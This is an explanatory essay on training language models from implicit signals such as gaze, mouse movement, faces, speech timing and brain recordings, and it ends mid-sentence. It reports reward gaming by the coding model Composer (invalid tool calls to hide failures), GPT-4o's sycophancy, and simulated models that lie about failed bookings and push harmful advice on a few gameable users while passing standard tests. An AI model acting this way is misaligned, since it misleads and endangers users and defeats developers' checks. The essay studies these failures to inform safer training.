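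Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. The developers fixed this by counting such requests as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions can be valuable, as in the Lisbon conversation, but here the reward favoured asking even when the request was clear. When the developers noticed that the model was making fewer edits, they changed the reward.

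Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than with simulated ones, because people who want working code will notice if they don't get it. That seems more plausible for programming than for companionship, where training on real users' heart reactions led Meta's chatbot to say goodbye.

### Predicting a choice from the mouse and eyes

Copying and accepting are single actions, but a program can also record how someone reads. Chang and colleagues tested whether such records show which reply a person prefers. Their dataset, IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), covers 1,336 tasks by 59 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They had removed another 24 workers after checking their summaries and the quality of the eye-tracking. Together, 27 of the 59 people completed 80% of the tasks.

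Each worker chose a topic she had probably heard of but didn't know well, and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 of the tasks she saw two models' replies side by side and said which was better. In the other 641 she saw one reply at a time, rated it and compared it with the previous one. After a calibration session, a program called WebGazer used her webcam to estimate where she was looking. About every 0.1 seconds, the website logged the positions of her gaze and mouse, including which character of the reply each was on.

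Some people read steadily to the end, some went back over earlier passages, and some hardly read the reply at all. On average, people looked most at the early part of a reply. The mouse followed the eyes closely on medium and long replies but only weakly on short ones. Long replies didn't fit in their text boxes, so people had to move the mouse into the box to scroll.

The researchers used these records to calculate features such as the time spent on each reply and the furthest point reached. To predict preferences, they gave these features and the lengths of the question and replies to a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They then used DPO to train eight small language models, with between one and four billion parameters, on the predicted preferences. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

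| Source of preference labels | Choices predicted correctly | Gain in score from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |
| Text of the replies only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and lengths, no mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and lengths, no gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze, mouse and lengths | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Text alone predicted the choices little better than chance, partly because the replies came from good models and seldom contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice. Reading behaviour clearly added information, but not much. If every prediction were equally reliable, 64% accuracy would provide about 0.06 bits of information per pair on the worker's choice. A developer would need many such records to learn as much as from one stated choice, though they require no extra effort from the user.

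The 64% accuracy is probably too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the answers they later tried to predict. With the full set of features, accuracy was 60.7%. Some features also covered the time when the worker was answering the preference question, so the mouse data may partly reflect her entering her answer.

### Better predictions, worse training

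The paper's two main results come from different reward models. The most accurate model used both gaze and mouse data but produced a gain of only 0.19. The model without gaze produced the largest gain, 0.35. The standard error of each gain is about 0.05, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model with both signals overfitted to noise in the gaze data. The mouse-based labels also made replies about 11% shorter, so the higher scores can't simply reflect a judge's preference for long answers.

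Surprisingly, labels that were wrong more than a third of the time worked better than the workers' own choices. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random forest also gave a confidence for each prediction, and the researchers used a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. The workers had only said which reply they preferred. Part of the advantage of mouse data may therefore come from knowing which preferences were strong, which developers could also learn by asking people how strongly they prefer a reply.

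The advantage of mouse data was greatest for long replies, which would fit with it coming from scrolling. Mouse data might be much less informative with another layout, such as a page that scrolls as a whole, and most phones have no mouse. A developer could record scrolling on a phone, but this study gives no evidence of how well that would work.

A check with human judges doesn't settle whether the gains are real. Two workers rated each reply that versions of Llama 3.2 3B gave to 30 prompts. Their overall ratings rose by 0.38 points after DPO with labels from gaze and mouse together. Ratings fell slightly after DPO with text-based labels, although the paper gives two different figures for the overall change (−0.41 and −0.05). The workers didn't rate the mouse-only version, which had the largest gain across the eight models. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, the gain as judged by GPT-4.1-mini was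 smaller with mouse-based labels (0.26) than with text-based ones (0.54).

The random forest also can't score a reply that nobody has read, since it needs the reader's movements as input. In reinforcement learning like InstructGPT's, a person would have to look at every reply the policy wrote. Chang and colleagues avoided this by using DPO on replies that workers had already seen, but they acknowledge that each new round of RLHF would need new readers. Meta's reward model can score unread replies because it predicts hearts from the text of the conversation. Developers could train a text-based reward model on preferences inferred from mouse movements, but it would learn the errors in those inferences.

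The workers had agreed to have their movements recorded, and the researchers stored no video. But Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without their consent.

### Laboratory eye-tracking and synthetic gaze

The weak results for gaze in IFLLM might be due to the webcams. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used a dedicated eye tracker that took 60 measurements a second. Working in a laboratory, 24 people read pairs of replies from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and chose the better of each pair. The researchers divided the 360 prompts into eight sets and assigned three people to each. Participants could skip prompts they didn't know enough about.

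People spent more time per word on rejected replies than on preferred ones, and their eyes stopped on the words more often. The effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations for reading time. If the differences were normally distributed, picking the reply with the shorter time per word would identify the preferred one about 58% of the time. On replies where all three participants had agreed, the effect was 0.26 standard deviations, or about 60%. Better equipment thus didn't produce a much stronger signal, although the two studies used different replies and measures.

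The labels "preferred" and "rejected" come from the original collection, not from the participants' own choices. The preferred replies were much longer, and people may skim long texts, so some of the difference in time per word could reflect length instead of quality.

The results also show why a developer can't assume that attention means approval. In IFLLM, people tended to spend longer on replies they liked and read further into them, but in the laboratory they spent longer on each word of rejected replies. These findings are compatible. If the Lisbon user rereads "a short climb from the tram stop" three times, she may be worried about the climb, but if she reads the whole page about the flat hotel, she is probably interested in it.

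Researchers have built models that predict gaze from text, to avoid needing equipment and readers. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) use such predictions as extra inputs to a reward model. They report that this method, GazeReward, significantly improves accuracy on established preference datasets. This reward model can score a new reply before anyone reads it, unlike the one based on IFLLM.

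The later laboratory study gives some reason for caution about synthetic gaze. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had a model predict reading times for the same replies. The predicted times for preferred and rejected replies differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, and the difference wasn't significant on the replies where the participants had agreed. The model was trained on only 800 sentences, none from a task in which people judged chatbot replies.

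Even an accurate gaze model would add no feedback from the current user, because it predicts gaze from text the reward model already has. It might help the reward model identify passages that readers in general find difficult or important, as training on ordinary text does. But it would predict the same pause at "a short climb from the tram stop" for a keen walker as for someone whose mother can't manage stairs.

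## Using faces, voices and brain signals

Gaze shows where the Lisbon user paused but not how she felt. Her face might show that, and so might a sigh if she were speaking to the model. Researchers have used facial expressions to train reward models for conversation, and have tried to read people's judgements from electrical activity and blood flow in the brain. These signals occur while a person is reading or listening, so they could show which part of a conversation led to a judgement. But in most of these studies the labels came from other sources, such as a language model, a sentiment dataset or a robot's known mistakes.

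### Dividing a session's rating with the help of faces

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the listener's facial reactions to divide a session's rating among its turns. The method is called GELI, for Global Explicit feedback (the rating) and Local Implicit feedback (the facial reactions). The paper applies it to CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video calls between people, averaging 31 minutes each. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during it.

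GELI's reward model reads the text of a conversation and gives each turn t a score r_t. If R is the session rating, the session-level loss is

(R − Σ r_t)², averaged over conversations.

Within one conversation, this loss doesn't distinguish good turns from bad ones, because when the scores' sum is too low, it raises them all equally. The reward model can still learn by comparing conversations, for example if a certain kind of question occurs mostly in highly rated sessions. But a call has about 160 turns and only one rating per listener. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on about 30,000 turns, the equivalent of fewer than 200 average calls. To save computation, they estimated each sum from a random sample of turns, a technique called randomized return decomposition (RRD).

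The facial signal supplies the missing detail. A classifier examined the listener's face in two-second windows. The signal f_t is 1 if the listener reacted to turn t with a positive expression and 0 otherwise. The facial loss is (f_t − r_t)², averaged over turns, and the combined loss is

λ · (session loss) + (1 − λ) · (facial loss), with λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the Lisbon user has her camera on during the Recovery conversation, in which the model first recommends the guesthouse and then corrects itself. She looks pleased after the last three of its six replies and rates the session 4. If λ = ½ and each reply can take any score, the combined loss is lowest when the first three replies score about 0.16 each and the last three about 1.16 each. These scores add up to 3.97, close to her rating. Splitting the rating evenly would give each reply 0.67.

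The rating therefore sets the total, and her facial expressions determine how the scores differ between replies. But the first two replies, which she quite liked, get the same 0.16 as the one about the guesthouse, because a neutral expression and a frown both count as 0.

### What the faces added

The table shows how well different reward models predicted session ratings, and how much higher they scored turns that drew a positive expression.

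| Reward model trained on | Squared error on session ratings | Extra score for turns with a positive expression |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (predicts the average rating) | 245 | 0 |
| Session ratings only (RRD) | 172 | 0.007 |
| Faces only | 1,546 | 0.256 |
| Both (GELI) | 177 | 0.063 |

Adding listeners' facial expressions made the reward model more sensitive to their reactions and hardly worsened its predictions of session ratings. Even so, GELI's error was only 28% lower than that of always predicting the average rating. To check the facial signal, Lee and colleagues asked people to read the transcript and judge whether the next turn would make the listener feel positive. Their ratings were only 0.087 higher for turns that had drawn a positive expression. The difference was statistically significant, but its small size suggests that words alone reveal little about a listener's facial reaction.

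The finished reward model takes only text as input, so it can score new replies without a camera. Lee and colleagues used it to train Llama 2 with PPO. They then showed 300 crowdworkers the earlier turns of a conversation and a set of possible replies, and asked which replies met various criteria.

| Share of replies chosen as | Llama 2 | Session ratings only | Faces only | GELI | Human reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
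| Positive | 26.7% | 16.3% | 25.3% | 44.3% | 16.3% |
| Showing emotional connection | 30.7% | 21.3% | 22.7% | 39.7% | 16.0% |
| From a partner they would talk to again | 28.0% | 11.3% | 26.0% | 41.7% | 17.3% |
| Sensible | 80.3% | 69.0% | 90.0% | 80.7% | 85.3% |

On the first three criteria, neither kind of feedback alone improved on the untuned model, but the two combined did. Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per method, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

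The human replies may have scored low partly because they were transcribed from real calls, mostly video calls, and transcribed speech can look clumsy beside written text. The workers judged how a reply read on the page. Nobody recorded the expressions of people talking to the trained model, so the study doesn't show that the model would have pleased them more.

### Letting a language model divide the rating

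A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), replaces GELI's facial rule with a language model. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the final rating, and told it to divide the rating into scores for one speaker's turns that added up to the total. In a second version, o3-mini also received a written description of the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and facial emotions during each turn. The researchers then trained a small text-only reward model to predict o3-mini's scores.

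This reduced the squared error on session ratings to about 25, with or without the descriptions. That doesn't show o3-mini divided the ratings correctly, because many divisions add up to the same total. With the descriptions, turns that drew a positive expression scored 0.012 higher than others, compared with 0.063 for GELI. Without them, there was practically no difference.

Crowdworkers again judged the trained models' replies. On CANDOR, they said they would talk again to the untuned Llama 2 in 16.3% of cases, the transcript-only version in 20.0%, the version with descriptions in 21.3% and GELI in 23.3%. Nonverbal cues added little to the transcript, and GELI's simple rule did at least as well. GELI's lead over Llama 2 on positivity shrank from 18 percentage points in the 2024 study to 4 in this one, although the workers now had more models to choose from.

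The cues seemed to help more in ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations. When workers chose which version they would talk to again, they picked the one with descriptions 39.9% of the time, the transcript-only version 31.1% and Llama 2 17.1%. But they considered 77% of the replies from the version with descriptions sensible and 76% specific, compared with 92% and 89% for Llama 2. Training on how people felt may have made the replies warmer but weakened their content.

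One reason for the small effect on CANDOR may be that the researchers averaged each signal over a whole turn. Turns last about 12 seconds on average, so a one-second frown would make up less than a tenth of the averaged signal. The researchers also warn that small changes to the prompt can change the scores considerably.

Other researchers simulate the user instead of filming a real one. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user updates its emotional state after every reply, and the reward is a score from 0 to 1 for that state. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores a simulated user's emotion as +1, 0 or −1 and compares several replies to the same message. These methods provide a reward for every reply without taking up anyone's time, but the reward is only a prediction of how a person would feel.

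### Pauses, interruptions and "mm-hm"

Speech contains reactions that typed messages lack. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines the main turn-taking events by who is speaking and who continues. The last column of the table lists some possible meanings of these events if the Lisbon user were talking to a voice assistant.

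| Event | Definition | What it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Silence within one person's turn | She is thinking, or hesitating over the price |
| Gap | Silence between one person's turn and the other's | She is surprised, or waiting for more |
| Successful interruption | One person starts talking and the other stops | The advice is wrong, or she has heard enough |
| Failed interruption | One person tries to take over, but the other keeps talking | She objected and the assistant ignored her |
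| Backchannel | A short signal of listening while the other person keeps talking | She agrees, or is just being polite |

An interruption could help with credit assignment. If a user says "no, wait, the stairs" just after the assistant mentions a short climb, the timing points to those words, which a thumbs-down at the end of the reply wouldn't do. A developer would still have to allow for the user's reaction time, as TAMER's designers did for key presses.

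Users' spoken reactions also depend on how well the assistant manages the conversation. Chen and colleagues describe assistants that mistake a pause for the end of a turn and start talking, stop when they hear "mm-hm", leave long silences, or keep talking when the user tries to interrupt. Some also lose track of the conversation after an interruption. If the Lisbon user interrupts because the assistant cut her off earlier, a developer who treats the interruption as a reaction to the hotel advice will wrongly penalise the advice.

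A large preference dataset for speech appeared in 2025, but it doesn't use such reactions as labels. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* describes more than 150,000 preference pairs made from conversations with Moshi, a voice chatbot that listens and speaks at the same time. An AI judge identified undesirable replies and proposed better ones, and the researchers trained the chatbot offline on these pairs. They report that its replies became more factual, safer and better suited to the context, and that human evaluators found improvements over whole conversations.

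The preferences therefore came from the AI judge rather than from the users whose conversations it rated. If a user sighed at a reply that the judge rated acceptable, the sigh alone would not have produced a preference pair. The dataset shows that developers can make training data from messy, overlapping speech, but not whether users' interruptions and hesitations are reliable enough to replace a judge.

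### Rewards for assistants that listen while speaking

An assistant that can listen and talk at once needs feedback on both what it says and when it says it. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier methods covered only one of these. ORISE, for example, rewards timing by rules based on when each party is speaking, not on what the words mean. They say preference-based methods, including the one used for Moshi, ignore detailed timing. The Moshi researchers, however, describe their preference pairs as varying in timing as well as content.

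Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter audio model to judge spoken dialogues with each speaker on a separate track. The model writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing, then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. A developer can tell from the analyses whether the assistant gave bad advice or just spoke too soon, but the score carries at most one bit and doesn't distinguish between these failures.

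Most of the training data was synthetic. The researchers rewrote text dialogues to include particular successes and errors, then turned them into 6,361 audio recordings totalling about 146 hours. They added 100 excerpts of conversations between people and 289 of conversations between people and assistants, which experts had labelled. The reward model's accuracy was 98.5% on new synthetic dialogues of the same kind, 86.8% on conversations between people and 77.3% on conversations with assistants.

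The last figure is the most relevant to training an assistant, but it comes from only 44 dialogues. The model classified 34 of them correctly, four more than GPT-4o. When trained without real conversations, it classified only 25 correctly, barely better than chance if good and bad dialogues were equally common. Synthetic interruptions evidently miss much of what happens in real ones. The experts also judged recordings of conversations they weren't part of, so their labels may not match how the speakers felt.

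Chen and colleagues have not yet used the model to train an assistant. They suggest that separate scores for content and timing might work better than the single score, since failing at either gets an assistant the same 0 as failing at both.

Developers can also reward an assistant's own sighs, laughs and breaths. *Speech LLMs That Breathe* (2026) combines five rewards for these sounds, covering their format, appropriateness, number, consistency with a reference recording and overall distribution. The rewards for number and distribution are meant to stop the model from overusing sounds such as breaths, which fit almost anywhere. These rewards make an assistant sound more natural, but they don't use the user's reactions.

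### Reading film reviews with electrodes on the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It responds within a fraction of a second, but the signal is weak, and muscle movements easily disturb it. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) tested whether EEG could replace preference labels. It used existing recordings of 12 people who had read 400 sentences from film reviews and tried to work out the sentiment of each.

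Harada and Oseki made the preference pairs from existing sentiment labels, always treating a positive sentence as preferred to a neutral or negative one, so the readers never compared two sentences or said which they liked. They trained a decoder based on Llama 3 8B to predict these preferences from the text and the EEG recorded as people looked at each word.

| Input to the decoder | Pairs predicted correctly |
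|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

The relevant comparison is with text alone, which gives a gain of 3.6 points rather than the 7.5 points over noise. If all pairs were equally hard, this gain would raise the information per pair from about 0.26 to 0.34 bits. The 3,640 test pairs came from only 400 sentences, so they provide much less evidence than 3,640 independent pairs would.

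Random noise is also a weak control because it lacks the regularities of real recordings. The EEG features depended on how long the readers looked at each word, so they may partly reflect the word's length or rarity. A stricter control would pair each sentence with the EEG from a different sentence. The researchers tested the decoder on new sentences but not on new people, so the study doesn't show that it would work for someone whose data wasn't used to train it.

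Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's labels to train GPT-2-large with DPO. The resulting model wrote more positive film reviews and did about as well as models trained on human ratings or on labels from the text-only decoder. Only 47 of the sentences had the human ratings needed for this comparison, which left 506 pairs. With all three kinds of label, the model only had to learn to prefer positive text, so similar results don't show that EEG can replace human preferences in general.

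Positive sentiment and preference can also conflict. The trained model was given the opening of a review that asked whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film. It answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film, but a reader might well have preferred a witty complaint. Measuring preference would require recording people as they read alternative replies and asking them to choose between the replies.

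### Satisfied or unsatisfied before the button press

A later EEG study, *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), did ask people for their own judgements. It was meant to help people who can't easily speak or type, for example because of the motor disease ALS. Ten healthy young adults each judged 130 computer-generated images. For each one, they read the prompt, saw the image and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They then rated it again, and the researchers discarded trials in which the two answers differed.

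The best decoder predicted the rating correctly 80.7% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the retained data was balanced between the two answers. The decoder used two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, so that it would not just be detecting finger movement. Accuracy was highest one to two seconds before the press, which supports the view that the signal came from the judgement.

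Discarding inconsistent answers makes the task easier, since people were least certain about those cases. If the decoder had to guess at random on one image in five and reached 80.7% on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 75%. The researchers also used the button press to know when to look for the judgement. The system is meant to help people who can't press a button, and its accuracy might be lower without that marker.

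Zhang and colleagues also used the decoder in a live system. If the decoder estimated less than a 50% chance that the user was satisfied, a language model rewrote the prompt and an image generator tried again. Neither model's weights changed, so this was not RLHF. The EEG indicated only whether to try again, so the language model rewrote the prompt without information about what was wrong. At the measured accuracy, the system would replace about one in five satisfactory images if it misjudged satisfactory and unsatisfactory images equally often. The researchers report that satisfaction improved, but a second attempt can improve some images even without a useful brain signal.

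### Blood oxygen, games and robots

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow and oxygen. It tolerates movement better than EEG but reacts more slowly. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled an agent, which was either a simulated robot or a character in one of two computer games. The researchers sometimes made the watched agents perform badly, and trained classifiers to detect this from the recordings.

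The average F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct, was 67% when the classifiers sorted performance into good and bad, and 46% when they sorted it into three grades. The classifiers transferred poorly to new people, though calibrating them on a small sample of a person's own data raised the scores by 17% and 41%. Every new user would probably need a calibration session before the signal became useful.

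The blood-oxygen signal arrives five to seven seconds after the event that caused it. Someone reading 240 words a minute covers 20 to 28 words in that time. The Lisbon user could already be reading about breakfast when her reaction to the short climb showed up. A developer could shift the credit back by a few seconds, as in TAMER, but people don't read every sentence at the same speed.

A later study, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube. It tested the decoded signal in three parts of the learning algorithm. The signal had little or no effect when added to the reward, helped modestly when it determined which experiences the robot trained on most, and helped most when it adjusted the robot's estimates of how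 valuable each action was. It worked best early in training, when the robot had learned little.

To check that the improvement came from the brain signal, the researchers randomly flipped some of the decoder's answers. The gains shrank as the answers became less accurate. This shows that correct answers helped, but they would have helped just as much from any other source. In both fNIRS studies, the labels described how well the agent had acted, not what the person thought of it. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ. They probably agree most of the time when a robot is moving a cube, but no outside standard could replace the person's own opinion when the choice is between a flat hotel and a scenic guesthouse.

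Earlier EEG studies had used a more direct signal, the error-related potential, which appears when someone notices a mistake. Several used it to train agents faster in games and simulated robot tasks. It is usually a yes-or-no signal, so it could show that the Lisbon user had noticed something wrong, but not whether it was the stairs or a spelling mistake.

### More signal for the developer and for the policy

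Some AI safety researchers hope that brain–computer interfaces will supply much richer data for alignment. Someone who answers questions for half an hour while wearing a recording device produces far more raw data than someone who only types. A model trained to predict brain activity as well as words might represent ideas in a more human way. Recordings might also distinguish reactions that a single approval score combines, such as amusement, disgust and embarrassment. People find it hard to report many such feelings at once.

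The amount of raw data is a poor measure of bandwidth. In the image study, 64 electrodes each took 1,000 measurements a second, so a two-second recording contained 128,000 numbers. At 80.7% accuracy, a prediction from a recording carries about 0.29 bits about whether the person was satisfied, while the person's button press carried up to one bit. Five feelings, each decoded with 80% accuracy, could provide about 1.4 bits in total if they were independent and each was present half the time. A form with five buttons could provide up to five bits if people could answer accurately.

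Researchers would also have to establish what each signal means. They could show people funny, disgusting and embarrassing material, ask them what they felt, and train a decoder on the answers, but the decoder would then depend on the same self-reports that brain data is supposed to improve on. Some of the relevant brain regions lie too deep for scalp sensors to record well, and implants require surgery. Simpler measures such as heart rate or skin conductance, or a more detailed rating form, might provide enough of the benefit at much lower cost.

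A more serious objection is that a policy can exploit a fine-grained signal. Suppose a hotel has no lift but has rooms on the ground floor. Falsely saying that it has a lift relieves 90% of users with mobility problems, while telling the truth relieves only 50%. A decoder that recognises relief, or its absence, with 80% accuracy detects relief in 74% of users who read the false claim and 50% of those who read the truth. At 95% accuracy, the figures are 86% and 50%. The better decoder therefore increases the advantage of lying from 24 to 36 percentage points, because it measures more accurately how users feel before they reach the hotel.

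Advocates of brain data accept this risk and argue that existing kinds of feedback have it too, to some extent. Both papers on dividing session ratings also warn that a model could use people's subtle facial expressions to manipulate them. Signals tied to particular moments make credit assignment easier whether or not the words that caused the reaction were true. A policy could learn which sentence about the lift relieves people most, and avoid mentioning stairs when that makes them tense.

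People also have less control over these signals than over a rating. The Lisbon user may be disappointed to learn that the charming guesthouse has 60 steps, but still give the reply a thumbs-up because she needed to know. If training used her disappointment instead of her rating, it would penalise the model for telling her.

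## Testing a feedback channel before and during training

Before releasing a model trained on a feedback signal, a developer can test whether that signal would penalise honest answers. The checks below start with those that need the fewest resources, so the developer can reject a bad channel before training on it.

| Step | What the developer does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts held-out choices with and without the signal | The gain over text alone is within the margin of error |
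| 2 | Replaces the signal with noise or a mismatched recording | Accuracy hardly falls |
| 3 | Tests on people absent from the training data | The gain disappears, overall or for one group |
| 4 | Compares the signal with later outcomes | The signal favours advice that turned out worse |
| 5 | Trains a small policy on the signal | The signal rises but people don't prefer the replies |
| 6 | Measures behaviour that the signal doesn't reward | Honesty or another quality falls past a limit set in advance |

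### One invented channel, from recordings to a decision

Suppose a company wants to use people's tone of voice as feedback for a spoken travel assistant. A program estimates from the sound of a user's answer how pleased she is with the last reply. The company recruits 500 volunteers. Each hears ten pairs of replies, reacts aloud to every reply, and then says which reply in each pair was better. The company sets aside 2,000 of the 5,000 pairs for testing.

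For step 1, the text-only model should have everything the company could use without the new signal, including the length of each reply and a transcript of the volunteer's words. It predicts 66% of the choices correctly, and adding tone raises this to 70%. On 200 pairs the model with tone is right and the text-only model is wrong, and on 120 pairs the reverse is true. The four-point gain has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, or somewhat more because each volunteer supplied several pairs.

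Random numbers would be too easy a control in step 2, as they were in the EEG study of film reviews, so the company retrains the model with the same volunteer's reaction to a different reply. The data still contains her usual way of speaking, but her reaction is no longer connected to the reply. Accuracy drops to 66.5%, so most of the gain came from her reaction to the reply. If accuracy had stayed near 70%, the model would mainly have been using tone to recognise who was speaking.

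Next, the company retrains without recordings from 100 of the volunteers and tests on those people. The gain shrinks to 2.5 points. It is 3 points for the 80 who are speaking their first language and 0.5 for the 20 who aren't. Twenty people are too few to establish that the gain is smaller for people who aren't speaking their first language, but the difference wouldn't have been visible in the average alone.

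For step 4, the company contacts 1,000 randomly chosen users after their trips. The hotel suited 71% of those who had sounded pleased and 70% of the others, so tone barely predicts the outcome. More worryingly, when the company checks the replies against the facts, it finds that users had sounded pleased after 63% of the replies that made a hotel sound better than it was (50 of 80) and after 50% of the rest (460 of 920).

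The company continues, because it also plans to reward accuracy. It trains a text-based reward model to predict tone, then trains three small policies that differ only in how much weight the predicted tone has in their reward. Each new user talks to one of these policies, chosen at random, and other people compare the replies with those of the policy that had no tone reward.

| Weight on predicted tone | None | Small | Large |
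|---|---|---|---|
| Replies after which users sounded pleased | 50% | 54% | 61% |
| Comparisons won against the policy with no tone reward | – | 53% | 49% |
| Replies with a false claim about a hotel | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Replies that mention a known drawback of the hotel | 62% | 55% | 31% |

The large weight fails step 5 because users sound happier but people don't prefer the replies. The small weight passes because people prefer its replies in 53% of 2,000 comparisons. Before training, the company had decided to accept a rise of at most two percentage points in false claims and a drop of at most three percentage points in mentioned drawbacks. The small weight stays within the first limit but breaks the second, by a clear margin for a sample of 1,000 replies per policy.

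The company therefore doesn't use tone as a reward. It can still use tone to choose which conversations labellers should read, and train on the labellers' verdicts. If the company hadn't set a limit in advance, it might well have gone ahead because of the 53%.

### Why a good predictor can become a bad reward

Meta's reward model for hearts passed a demanding version of step 1, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten chatbots. But Han and colleagues point out that none of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts, and the policies that were trained this way said goodbye too often.

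A simplified example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a chatbot's score equals its quality plus twice the share of its replies that contain a goodbye. Ten existing chatbots differ in quality by up to one point, and all say goodbye in 0.7% to 0.9% of replies. Goodbyes then change their relative scores by at most 0.004 points, so the scores rank the chatbots almost perfectly by quality. But a new chatbot trained on the score can add a goodbye to every reply and gain nearly two points, which is more than the gap between the best existing chatbot and the worst.

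A correlation thus tests a score only on the differences among existing models, while training favours any change that raises the score. Developers can guard against the changes they know about. Han and colleagues made sure that their reward model had little preference for long or short replies, and average length changed by no more than 2%, but this check couldn't detect goodbyes.

The prediction of hearts held up after training, since both policies earned more of them. But the link between hearts and a useful conversation, which the correlation of 0.95 had never measured, weakened. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block bad releases only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, safety and instruction following.

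Training can also weaken a signal by changing what users believe, as in the study of simulated hindsight. A developer should therefore repeat steps 5 and 6 on copies of the policy saved during training, collecting new judgements of each copy's replies. The developer should stop training when the signal keeps rising but the judgements don't improve.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran offline tests, a trial with users and hands-on checks before it released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

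The offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update's training had used thumbs ratings as a reward, so good ratings were weak evidence that the replies had improved in other ways.

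Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style. None of the hands-on testing explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it. When the testers' impressions conflicted with the favourable numbers, OpenAI relied on the numbers.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

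OpenAI knows first-hand which signals it added, what its tests showed and what its testers reported, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct way to measure that signal's contribution.

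Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, without explaining how it would measure that.

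### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in simulation that such training could lead a model to manipulate and deceive users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, with users played by other language models. In each round, they trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations using KTO, a method that can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paired comparisons.

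In the four kinds of conversation, users asked for help with problems such as drinking, advice on trying something harmful, opinions on politics, or a booking. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drinking, theft or violence when users wanted to hear that. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

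At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the conversations about personal problems so that most users rewarded sound advice and as few as 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and give the others sound advice. It could identify the gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a separate test, the model still targeted gameable users when the notes did not state these traits directly.

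Spot checks can easily miss this. If 2% of users are affected, a reviewer who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test prompts didn't contain the cues it had learned to respond to. The real proportion of gameable users may be below 2%. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, though a vulnerable user won't necessarily reward harmful advice.

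Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

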